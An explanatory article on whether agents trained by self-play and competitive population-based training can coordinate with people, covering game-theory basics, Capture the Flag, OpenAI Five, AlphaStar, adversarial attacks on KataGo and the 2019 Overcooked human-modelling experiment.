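# Can AI agents trained in competitive populations work well with people?

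## The games, the training methods and the two kinds of human partner

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies several learning programs, or agents, acting in a shared environment. Its best-known results come from games. Agents that practised against copies of themselves became superhuman at chess and Go, and related methods produced strong players of poker and the strategy video game StarCraft. In the two-player forms of these games, whatever one side wins, the other loses.

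People often want a machine to help with a task, or to be a colleague who does half of it. Since 2018, researchers have been testing whether agents trained through competition can work with people this way, at first in the team video games Capture the Flag and Dota 2. The answer depends on the kind of game, which other players the agent encountered in training, and whether the agent and the person have the same goal.

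### Rewards, policies and three kinds of game

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it has observed. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights so that actions which led to high reward become more probable. What counts is the total over time, which Samvelyan (2025), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, writes as

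R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Distant rewards keep almost their full weight when γ is near 1 and lose weight as γ falls, until only the next few rewards matter when γ is near 0.

When an agent shares its environment with others, its reward also depends on what they do, so how good its policy is depends on their policies. A best response to a given set of policies is the policy that scores highest when playing with or against them.

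Game theorists sort games by how closely the players' rewards align. Two people, Ana and Ben, walking toward each other in a narrow corridor can illustrate all the types, depending on what each wants. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is Ana's reward and the second is Ben's.

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward. Suppose Ana and Ben face each other and only want to get past. Each steps to their own right or left. They pass if both step right or both step left, and block each other otherwise.

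| Common-payoff | Ben: own right | Ben: own left |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: own right | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ana: own left | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a zero-sum game one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Now Ben is a defender whose job is to stop Ana.

| Zero-sum | Ben: own right | Ben: own left |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: own right | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Ana: own left | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *VS-Bench* (2025) formally defines these as games in which the players' rewards are neither always identical nor always opposite. In the game of Chicken, for example, Ana and Ben both want to avoid a collision, but each would like the other to step aside. The payoffs here come from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020).

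| Mixed-motive | Ben: step aside | Ben: go straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: step aside | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| Ana: go straight | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Team sports combine competition and cooperation. Football is zero-sum between the two teams, but players on the same team share a reward, so an agent from competitive training may well have had teammates.

The zero-sum case is unusually convenient for training because a player can protect herself without knowing what her opponent will do. When Ben is trying to block her, Ana can choose a side at random with even odds, and her average reward will be 0 whatever he does. If Ben randomises in the same way, neither can gain by changing policy alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Hanabi Challenge* that the equilibria of two-player zero-sum games are interchangeable. A player can use a policy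 from one equilibrium against an opponent using a policy from another and lose nothing by it. The friendly corridor has two good equilibria, right with right and left with left, but a player following one does badly with a partner following the other.

Pure conflict is also rare. There are 144 distinct games with two players and two actions if games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the outcomes, and Dafoe and colleagues note that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Yet in their rough keyword count, 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers.

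### Self-play and population-based training

Self-play is training in which a learning agent or its past versions control every player in the game.

1. The researchers start with a policy that acts more or less at random and put a copy of it in every seat.
2. The copies play a batch of games, and the program records what each one observed, did and received.
3. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions with better-than-expected results become more probable.
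4. The new policy takes over all the seats, and the cycle starts again.

In a zero-sum game, self-play supplies an opponent of matching strength at every stage. Training can also cycle, because a policy that learns to beat its latest version may lose the ability to beat an older one. Samvelyan describes two remedies. Fictitious self-play draws opponents evenly from all past versions, which wastes many games on weak ones. Prioritised fictitious self-play chooses opponents according to the agent's win rate x against each. One common rule gives an opponent the weight x(1 − x), so a past version the agent beats half the time gets 0.25 and one it beats nine times in ten gets 0.09.

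Population-based training (PBT) trains many agents at once. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues introduced it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) as a way to tune hyperparameters, the settings of the learning algorithm, such as how far each update moves the weights. Their reinforcement-learning experiments used populations of 10 to 80 agents. One version has these steps.

1. Each agent trains for between one and ten million steps, with its own weights and its own hyperparameters.
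2. The program ranks the agents by their average reward over the last ten episodes.
3. An agent in the bottom 20% discards its weights and hyperparameters and copies those of a randomly chosen agent in the top 20%.
4. The program multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8, at random, and training resumes.

PBT does not require an opponent. Jaderberg and colleagues applied it to single-player Atari games, where it raised the average score on four games from 147% to 181% of the human level, and to English–German translation. Each agent in those populations did its task alone. Members of a population can also train as partners. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) drew pairs of agents from a population, trained them together on a cooking game with a shared reward, and replaced the worst with altered copies of the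 best. A competitive population is a special case in which the agents train together in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, either one against one or team against team.

"Trained in a population" and "trained in competition" are therefore separate facts about an agent, and all four combinations exist.

| | With opponents | Without opponents |
|---|---|---|
| One learning agent | Self-play at Go | Self-play in a cooperative cooking game |
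| A population | PBT in Capture the Flag | PBT in a cooperative cooking game |

The literature uses these terms more loosely. For example, *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) counts population-based training as one kind of self-play.

### Conventions and strangers

Suppose two copies of an agent learn the friendly corridor by self-play, and the untrained policy happens to step right 55% of the time. Stepping right then succeeds in 55% of meetings and stepping left in 45%. Training strengthens this bias until both copies always step right. A second run that starts with the opposite bias ends with both copies always stepping left. Each run earns the maximum reward and arrives at a convention, which is one of several equally good ways to coordinate and works only if both partners use it. Lerer (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally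 Augmented Self-Play*, describes a group's conventions as a choice of equilibrium and warns that an agent trained apart from the group is likely to settle on the wrong one.

Agents trained together can develop conventions that conflict with human ones. *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes simulated agents that learned to avoid collisions without communicating. Two identical agents passed each other on the right, but two agents of different sizes and speeds passed on the left, contrary to the human norm.

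A self-play score cannot expose the problem, since both partners come from the same run. Cross-play can: it is a test that pairs agents from separate training runs that have never met. Let A₁ and A₂ be the policies that run A produced for the first and second seat, B₁ and B₂ those from run B, and J the expected total reward of a pair. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the standard formula:

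XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

The cross-play score is the average score over all pairs of different runs, and the self-play score is the average score when each run is paired with itself. Researchers subtract the first from the second to get the gap. If five of ten corridor runs learned "right" and the other five learned "left", the self-play score is 1. Of the 45 possible pairs of different runs, 20 agree, so the cross-play score is about 0.44 and the gap is about 0.56.

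In most studies, the "strangers" are runs of one program that differ only in their random starting point, which seems like an easy test. To check whether it is, Wolski and colleagues also varied the code. They trained 22 versions of one algorithm eight times each on the cooperative game Yokai, discarded 11 versions that scored too low in self-play, and paired up agents from the other 11. Agents from separate runs of the same version averaged 4.89 together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. Varying only the random starting point therefore seems to be an adequate test, at least for that game and algorithm. Human partners are a different kind of stranger, because their habits don't come from a training run.

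Zero-shot coordination means working well with a new partner at first meeting, without practicing together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* for a narrower formal problem, in which several designers agree on a general learning rule, train their agents separately, and then pair them. Every partner has therefore also been trained to work with unfamiliar partners. Human partners have not agreed to any such rule, although Hu and colleagues also tested their agents with human players.

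The older term is ad hoc teamwork. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the idea to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues set the formal challenge of building an agent that can join previously unknown teammates on a task to which each of them can contribute. They compare this to pick-up football, where a good player quickly works out whether to lead or support. To compare two agents, they proposed drawing a competent team from a pool, removing one member at random, putting each agent in the empty place in turn and recording the team's score. The agent with the higher total over many teams and tasks is the better ad hoc teammate.

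Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, list three assumptions behind ad hoc teamwork: the agent has had no chance to coordinate beforehand, it cannot reprogram its teammates, and everyone shares an objective, though they may also have private ones that do not conflict with it. They treat zero-shot coordination as the special case in which all rewards are identical. An ad hoc teammate can usually watch the others and adjust during the task, whereas in zero-shot coordination Hu and colleagues fix the policy before the partners meet.

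People in corridors do adjust to each other. In *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?* (2022), researchers watched pairs of laboratory members, playing a shop clerk and a customer, pass each other in the narrow aisles of a mock shop. The two rarely ended up on the same side after stepping aside, and when they did, one stopped and let the other pass.

Language models can play a game from a written description without being trained on it, but their conventions can also clash. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), one model used a lamp to signal whether it had seen a cat or a dog, and another model guessed the animal. Gemini 3 Pro lit the lamp for a cat, but GPT-5.2 took a lit lamp to mean a dog and called that the natural convention in its written reasoning.

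### Overcooked and Hanabi

Much of the research uses two common-payoff games. One is Overcooked, a video game set in a shared kitchen. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version on a grid. On each time step, a cook takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of them. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, move the soup to a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery gives both players a reward of 20. Carroll and colleagues scored the first 400 steps of each game.

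The experiments used five kitchens, each posing a different problem. In Cramped Room, the cooks mostly have to avoid bumping into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for a different part of the job. In Coordination Ring, the cooks move between opposite corners of a loop and can easily block each other. Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, it is efficient, though not obvious, to pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it.

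Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players hold four or five cards each, facing outward, so they see every hand but their own.

On each turn a player does one of three things:

- give a hint, which costs one of the team's eight information tokens and points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand;
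- discard a card, which recovers a token;
- play a card, which joins its stack if it is next in order and otherwise costs the team one of its three lives.

Completing a stack also recovers a token. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when everyone has had one more turn after the last card is drawn. The score is the number of cards in the stacks, at most 25. Under the published rules, a team that runs out of lives scores zero, but many research papers count the cards played up to that point, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

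Bard and colleagues calculate that a game allows at most 29 hints, too few to give both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards that the team needs. Good players therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content. Since hints are scarce, a teammate who uses one to point out your only red card probably means that you can play it, so you play it without knowing its rank. How much to read into a hint depends on convention, and a partner with different conventions will read it differently.

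### Teammates and assistants

In both games the agent is a teammate, because it and the person share a known score. An assistant, by contrast, must serve a goal that only the person knows. For example, someone playing Overcooked may want to learn the recipe by making the soup alone, a goal that the 20 points per delivery do not reflect. The assistant has to infer the goal from what the person does, says or corrects, which researchers formalise as an assistance game.

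Dafoe and colleagues make a related distinction between "horizontal" coordination, which involves several parties whose preferences all count, and "vertical" coordination, in which one party, the principal, has priority and the machine acts on that party's behalf. If the vertical relationship works as it should, person and machine have purely common interests. The assistant, too, is then in a common-payoff game, but it cannot observe the payoffs.

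An agent meant to work with people can be judged on four things. The first is skill, meaning how well it scores with its own copies or against strong opponents. The second is whether it coordinates with a stranger. The third is whether people want it as a partner, judging by their ratings or by whom they pick when they have a choice. The fourth is whether it pursues the person's own goal. A joint score in Overcooked mainly measures coordination, and does so imperfectly, since a fast agent can raise the total by doing most of the cooking itself. Whether the person enjoyed the game, or had wanted to do the cooking, has to be measured separately.

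## 2018 to 2019: agents trained in competition get human teammates

In 2018, Alphabet's AI laboratory DeepMind put people and agents on the same teams in Capture the Flag, a mode of the first-person video game Quake III Arena. A year later, OpenAI did the same in the strategy game Dota 2. Neither company had trained its agents with people, and both reported that the mixed teams worked. They had strong evidence that the agents were skilled, but much weaker evidence that the agents coordinated with people.

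### How the Capture the Flag agents learned

Each team has a flag at its base. A player scores by touching the other team's flag, carrying it home and touching their own flag, which must be at the base. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their base and makes them drop the flag if they are carrying it. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents in games of two against two. Each agent received a small image from its own viewpoint 15 times a second and responded through a simulated gamepad. It could not see what its teammate saw or send messages. The population had 30 agents, each with its own network, and training ran for about 450,000 games. Wan (2019) equates this to roughly four years of play per agent.

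Each training game began in the same way.

1. The program generated a new indoor maze or, in a separate set of experiments, picked one of about 1,000 outdoor landscapes.
2. It drew one agent at random from the population.
3. It drew three more agents, favouring those of similar skill to the first.
4. It split the four at random into two teams.

The program tracked skill with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings gives the probability of winning. If P is the estimated chance that the first agent beats another, the other agent's weight in the draw was proportional to

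exp(−(P − ½)² / 2σ²), with σ = 1/6

An equally skilled agent has a weight of 1. One that the first agent beats two-thirds of the time has a weight of 0.61, and one it beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.06. Jaderberg and colleagues wanted uncertain outcomes because agents learn little from games whose winner is easy to predict.

The random split meant that an agent's partner in one game could be its opponent in the next. DeepMind had used fixed pairs at first, but Jaderberg told Lu (2019), in *DeepMind's AI gamer is a better teammate than human players*, that one agent in a pair could become a freeloader and "just sit in the corner and do nothing". DeepMind addressed this by pairing agents at random and varying the maps.

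The agents' ultimate aim was to win, but agents rewarded only for the result learned nothing, because a single result at the end of 4,500 steps is too little to learn from. The discount factor γ was 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away (just under seven seconds) kept only 37% of its value. To provide earlier rewards, the training used the game's points, which it awards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag, getting tagged or having a teammate capture a flag. Each agent had its own table, w, that converted these events into an internal reward. The researchers decided which events counted as good or bad, and the program drew the initial sizes of the rewards at random.

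Training then had two levels. At the inner level, reinforcement learning adjusted the policy π while the table stayed fixed:

J_inner(π | w) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w(ρₜ) ]

Here ρₜ is the game event at step t, w(ρₜ) is the internal reward for it, and E is the average over maps and over teammates and opponents from the population. Training adjusted the agent's policy to maximize the expected discounted sum of internal rewards.

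The outer level adjusted the table and the hyperparameters, φ:

J_outer(w, φ) = E[ P(π's team wins) ], where π is the policy that the inner level learns with w and φ

The best table is the one that leads an agent to learn a winning policy, and population-based training searched for it. From time to time, the program compared two agents' ratings. If one was clearly weaker, it copied the other's network, table and hyperparameters. Each copied number then had a 5% chance of changing by 20%, up or down. At least 1,000 games had to pass before the next change. During training, the reward for picking up the opponents' flag shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled.

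Both averages include teammates drawn from the population, so an agent had to do well with changing partners. Jaderberg and colleagues call this closely related to ad hoc teamwork. But the partners were less varied than one might expect from the number 30, because all the agents learned by the same method and weak ones regularly became copies of strong ones. The researchers list the difficulty of keeping the population diverse as a limitation.

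### The tournament with 40 people

Forty people with experience of first-person games took part, in groups of eight. After two practice games against scripted bots, each person played seven games on unfamiliar indoor maps. Their teammates and opponents were a random mix of other participants, fully trained agents and a simpler version of the agents. Nobody told the players which of the others were agents, and the players could not communicate.

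Teams of two humans captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. Humans beat a pair of agents only when paired with an agent themselves, and these mixed teams won 5% of the time. Jaderberg and colleagues concluded that the agents could cooperate with teammates they had never seen, including humans. According to Lu, mixed teams also outperformed teams of two humans.

Some of the agents' advantage came from faster reactions and better accuracy. They took 258 milliseconds on average to respond to an opponent who came into view, compared with 559 for humans, and 80% of their tags hit, compared with 48%. When the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents still had the higher win rate. In a further study, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) trained *Capture the Flag* agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds, and strong human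 players won only 21% of their games against them.

People did better when they could talk and prepare. Two professional games testers practised as a team against a fixed pair of agents. On randomly generated maps, they won 25% of games and drew 6.3%, even after 12 hours of practice. On a single complicated, unchanging map, they were winning consistently after six hours. They had worked out and mapped the agents' preferred routes, and they talked to time their captures around them. IEEE Spectrum notes that this result appeared only in a supplement to the *Science* version of the study. The human pairs in the tournament were randomly matched and could not talk, so their results probably understate what human teamwork can achieve.

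Jaderberg and colleagues announced in 2019 that, in a survey, tournament participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. Lu reports that players preferred AI teammates, which Wojciech Czarnecki of DeepMind thought might be because the agents were more goal-directed and cooperative. The players did not know who was an agent, so labels could not have biased their ratings. But the announcement doesn't include the wording of the question or the number of people who answered, and the tournament had only 40 players. The agents were also much better at the game, and people may call a teammate collaborative because the team won. A single rating cannot separate the effect of the agents' behaviour from the effect of winning. *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024), which reports later tests with the team game Honor of Kings, used separate scales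 for the agent's behaviour, the player's enjoyment and overall preference.

### OpenAI Five and team spirit

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy a structure in each other's base. Each player controls a "hero" with its own abilities, and a game takes about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five played a slightly restricted version with 17 of the 117 heroes. Five copies of one network controlled the team's five heroes, and the copies received nearly identical observations, plus a signal indicating which hero each one controlled (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

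OpenAI Five learned by self-play over ten months. It played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against past versions, so its opponents varied somewhat, but its teammates were always copies of itself. On 13 April 2019, it beat OG, the world champions, by two games to none. It then played the public for four days and won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games, although the human side abandoned 3,140 of them.

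The researchers gave each hero rewards for useful events such as earning gold, and subtracted the average reward of the opposing team so that the game stayed zero-sum. A weight they called "team spirit", τ, determined how much of the reward teammates shared. If hero i earned ρᵢ and the team's average was ρ̄, the hero received

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Suppose one hero earns 10 and the other four earn nothing, so that the average is 2.

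| Team spirit τ | Hero who earned the reward | Each teammate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted τ = 1, because the goal was for the whole team to win. But when heroes share every reward, linking a reward to the hero whose action earned it is hard, so they started τ at 0.3 and raised it to 1 during training. In short experiments, τ = 0 worked best at first, and 0.5 overtook it as the agents improved. They also briefly tried picking one of four values at random for each game, hoping that the agents would explore both selfless and selfish styles of play, but dropped the idea because it did not seem to help.

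Team spirit gives an agent an incentive to help its teammates, but it does not teach the agent what an unfamiliar teammate is likely to do. During training, all five agents on a team followed the same policy, and with τ = 1 they received the same reward. The corridor agents in the previous section developed their incompatible conventions under the same conditions.

OpenAI nevertheless announced in April 2019 that the agents could play alongside people without further training. The company had considered staging such a match at a tournament the year before, but had assumed that the agents would need dedicated training. It was "very surprised this worked as well as it did". Testers said they felt supported by their AI teammates, learned from them and generally had fun. Sheever, a Dota 2 commentator, said the agent controlling the hero Viper "believed in me". It died trying to help her, acting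 as if she knew what she was doing when, she said, she did not.

These remarks suggest that some people enjoyed having the agents as partners, but the company selected them from its own testers' comments, and the announcement includes no measurements of the cooperative mode. The 99.4% win rate comes from games in which the agents controlled a whole team. The apparent trust in Sheever's story may also have been a failure to recognise that the partner was different. An agent that has only ever had copies of itself as teammates may treat a human's reckless attack as a sound one, since a copy would rarely attack without good reason.

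### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top "grandmaster" level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, took the idea of varied opponents further. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025), it first learned to imitate recorded human games and then improved through self-play and a "league" of agents. Berner and colleagues write that some agents in the league trained to beat particular subsets of the others. When such a specialist finds a weakness in the main agent, it keeps winning until the main agent learns a defence. The league also kept frozen past versions of agents as opponents.

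OpenAI Five used its past versions as opponents in a simpler way. Each version had a score, and those with higher scores were picked more often. A version's score fell whenever the current agent beat it, so the agent more often played versions that could still win.

AlphaStar played one against one, so its league gave it a variety of opponents but no teammates. Researchers later used the same idea to vary an agent's training partners. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), for example, found that including past versions of those partners was critical to how well the agent worked with people.

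### Skill and coordination

A team with an agent on it may win because the agent coordinates well with its human teammate, or simply because the agent is very good. Carroll and colleagues raised this objection in 2019. The rating formula that Jaderberg and colleagues used for Capture the Flag shows how far skill alone can go. They assumed that a team's strength is the sum of its members' ratings. If D is the first team's total minus the second team's, then

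P(first team wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

This formula has no term for how well two players work together. Wan reports ratings of 1600 for the agents, 1300 for strong human players (the top 20% of participants) and 1050 for average ones (the rest).

A hypothetical oblivious agent is rated 1600 but plays as if its teammate did not exist. The formula gives the following chances of winning. In the third row, the agent also gets in its teammate's way, which lowers the team's rating by 100 points.

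| First team | Second team | D | First team wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two average humans | Two average humans | 0 | 50% |
| Average human and oblivious agent | Two average humans | 550 | 96% |
| Average human and obstructive agent | Two average humans | 450 | 93% |
| Average human and oblivious agent | Two agents | −550 | 4% |
| Two average humans | Two agents | −1,100 | 0.2% |

Replacing one of the humans with the oblivious agent raises the team's chance of winning from 50% to 96%. The obstructive agent raises it to 93%, even though it coordinates worse than the human it replaced. Mixed teams' wins against human teams are therefore weak evidence about coordination.

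Individual skill is also enough to explain the 5% win rate against pairs of agents. The formula predicts 4% for an average human with an agent, 15% for a strong human with an agent, and about 6% for the mixture of players in the tournament. It also predicts that two average humans would beat two agents only about once in 560 games, so it is unsurprising that no pair of humans did. This does not prove that the agents failed to coordinate, because the researchers fitted the human ratings to games from the same tournament, and any effect of good or bad teamwork could already have shifted those ratings.

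Jaderberg and colleagues also ran a test without opponents, in which two copies of an agent fetched as many flags as they could. The full agents averaged 37 flags per game, compared with 14 for the scripted bots and 9 for agents from ordinary self-play with hand-set rewards. The researchers present this as a measure of cooperation, but it might equally reflect how quickly each agent finds its way through a maze. A score for one agent playing alone would have helped to separate the two. The test also cannot show how an agent works with an unfamiliar partner, because the partners were copies.

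Jaderberg gave another example of teamwork in an interview with The New York Times, quoted in Futurism's *Pwning Your Friends*. "How you define teamwork is not something I want to tackle," he said, but he pointed out that an agent would wait in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear, which makes sense only if it relies on its teammates. This is a division of labour, since the flag returns to the base after a teammate captures it. But the tactic works with any teammate who can score, so the agent does not have to notice how a particular teammate plays or adapt to it.

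To isolate coordination, researchers would have to hold individual skill constant. They could train a second agent that cannot see its teammate but plays as well as the first in one-on-one games. Each agent would then play with the same people against the same opponents. If the agent that can see its teammate wins more often, the difference comes from how it responds to that teammate.

Another comparison would measure how much worse an agent does when its partner is a person. The Capture the Flag population reached the average human's rating after around 100,000 training games, so an early version of the agent could stand in for a human of equal skill. Researchers would pair a fully trained agent first with this early version and then with a person who plays equally well one-on-one, again against the same opponents. A lower win rate with the person would suggest that the agent's teamwork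 depends partly on having a partner from its own population.

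## 2019: Overcooked and the case that cooperation needs different training

A strong agent can make up for poor teamwork by outplaying its opponents. Carroll and colleagues, from the University of California, Berkeley, and Princeton University, used a version of Overcooked with no opponents, in which a pair scores only by delivering soup. They used the game to test an argument about why agents that defeat human experts might still make poor partners.

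### The argument from zero-sum games

The argument has four steps.

1. An agent that trains with copies of itself never meets a person, so people will put it in situations that its training did not cover.
2. In a two-player zero-sum game this does little harm. An equilibrium policy guarantees a certain average reward against any opponent, and human mistakes can only raise it.
3. A common-payoff game offers no such guarantee. A partner's mistakes cost the agent too, especially if it did not allow for them.
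4. Success in competition is therefore no reason to expect success in cooperation, and an agent meant to cooperate with people should learn about human behaviour during training.

The second and third steps follow from the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Let J(π, σ) be the agent's expected total reward when it follows policy π and the other player follows σ, and let π\* and σ\* be an equilibrium. No change of σ then helps the other player, so in a zero-sum game no change of σ hurts the agent:

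J(π\*, σ) ≥ J(π\*, σ\*) = v, for every σ

The number v is the value of the game, which is 0 in the corridor where Ben tries to block Ana.

In a common-payoff game, the other player's gain is also the agent's gain, and the same condition turns the inequality round:

J(π\*, σ) ≤ J(π\*, σ\*), for every σ

The equilibrium score is now a ceiling, because a partner who departs from σ\* can only leave the score unchanged or lower it. The definition of an equilibrium doesn't limit how far it can fall. In Forced Coordination, the kitchen where neither cook can serve a soup alone, the score is zero if the partner stands still, however good the agent is.

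Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with two small game trees. In both, the agent chooses left or right, and then the person chooses left or right. Each outcome gives the agent the same payoff in both trees.

| | Person goes left | Person goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes left | 1 | 8 |
| Agent goes right | 3 | 7 |

In the zero-sum version, the person wants the agent's payoff to be low and should always answer left. Going left would therefore earn the agent 1 and going right 3, so it goes right. If the person mistakenly goes right too, the agent gets 7 instead of 3.

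In the common-payoff version, both players want a high payoff, and the person should always respond by going right. The agent goes left and expects 8. If the person mistakenly goes left, both get 1, the worst result in the table.

The agent's best choice depends on how often the person slips. If the probability of a slip is p, going left earns 8 − 7p on average and going right earns 7 − 4p, so going right is better when p is above one-third. An agent that has only played with competent copies of itself has had no chance to learn p.

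*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) draws the same contrast between competitive and cooperative games, but emphasizes clashing conventions more than human mistakes.

### Limits of the zero-sum guarantee

The guarantee holds for two sides but can fail with three, even if the rewards still add up to zero. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two loses 2 while they gain 1 each. "Everyone chooses heads" is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone loses 2. But if Ben and Chloe both switch to tails, Ana loses 2 by sticking to heads, her equilibrium policy. She has to know which convention the others follow, just as in the friendly corridor.

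Team games such as Capture the Flag have two sides, so the guarantee can hold for a team as long as a single equilibrium policy controls all its members. If a person replaces one of them, the guarantee no longer holds for the remaining agent, because its teammate's mistakes can now hurt its results.

Even with two players, the guarantee holds only for a true equilibrium policy, which training merely approximates. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, showed how large the difference can be by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. In Go, players take turns placing stones, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and end the game by passing one after the other. KataGo learned by self-play and combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

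Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies, but had no access to the network's weights. It first played older versions of KataGo. As its win rate rose, it moved on to newer versions, then to versions that searched more.

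The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early, when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then blocked this trick and trained again. The next adversary led KataGo to lose a large ring-shaped group of stones. It won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

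Both adversaries play Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, yet they beat KataGo, which beats professionals and would easily beat those amateurs. An equilibrium policy could not be beaten this way. Human experts have also learned the ring attack and used it against several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had been adding ring positions to the program's training games since December 2022. For the second, the researchers put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a winning attack and the program then learned to answer it. For the third, they trained a Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in case the original design was at fault. They then trained a new adversary against each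 program. The table gives each adversary's win rate when the defending program made 65,536 search steps per move.

| Defence | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Ring positions added to training | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

Training against a particular attack worked against that attack, and after the nine rounds the program lost only a few per cent of its games to the earlier adversaries. But slightly different rings still fooled it, although human players find them no harder to deal with. The adversary in the second row needed 26% of the computing power used for the program it beat. Another adversary won 91% of games at 512 search steps with a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot legally recapture.

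With the network design ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. An agent whose only opponent matches it in strength and reasoning may stop exploring and so keep misjudging some positions. They suggest that methods that maintain a population of strategies might find and remove such weaknesses.

The second step of the argument is therefore too strong for trained agents, because an opponent's bad moves can hurt them. But finding the moves that do took a long, directed search, and KataGo had beaten strong human players without anyone discovering them by accident. For cooperation, the practical question is whether an ordinary partner, who is not looking for weaknesses, can make a self-play agent fail.

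### The experiment: practising with imitation humans

To give an agent some experience of people, Carroll and colleagues built models of human players by behaviour cloning. This method trains a network to predict which action a person took in a given state of the game. It minimises the average of

−log p(a | s)

where a is the person's action and p(a | s) is the probability that the model gave it in state s. The penalty is small when the model thought the action likely and grows quickly as that probability approaches zero.

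The researchers collected games between pairs of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They dropped incomplete games and those that scored below roughly what one person could manage alone, which left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long. They randomly split these in half and trained a model on each half. They used one model as a training partner and kept the other, the human proxy, for testing.

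Because there was so little data, the researchers gave the models 64 hand-chosen facts about the kitchen, such as the relative position of the nearest onion, instead of the full state. The models also tended to get stuck, sometimes by walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same place.

The main comparison involved three kinds of agent:

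- one trained by self-play;
- one trained by PBT, in a population of three;
- one trained with the cloned model as its partner, which amounts to searching for a best response to that model.

An agent that practised with a competent clone from the start often learned to let the clone do the work. The researchers therefore began with self-play and gradually shifted to the clone until it was the only partner. In Forced Coordination, where neither cook could score by leaving all the work to the other, they used the clone throughout.

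Self-play and PBT agents scored very well with their own training partners. They did much worse with the human proxy, and struggled to match the score the cloned model got with it. The agent trained with the cloned model did better with the proxy. The proxy's poor play could not explain the whole difference, because an agent trained directly with the proxy scored far higher than the self-play agents.

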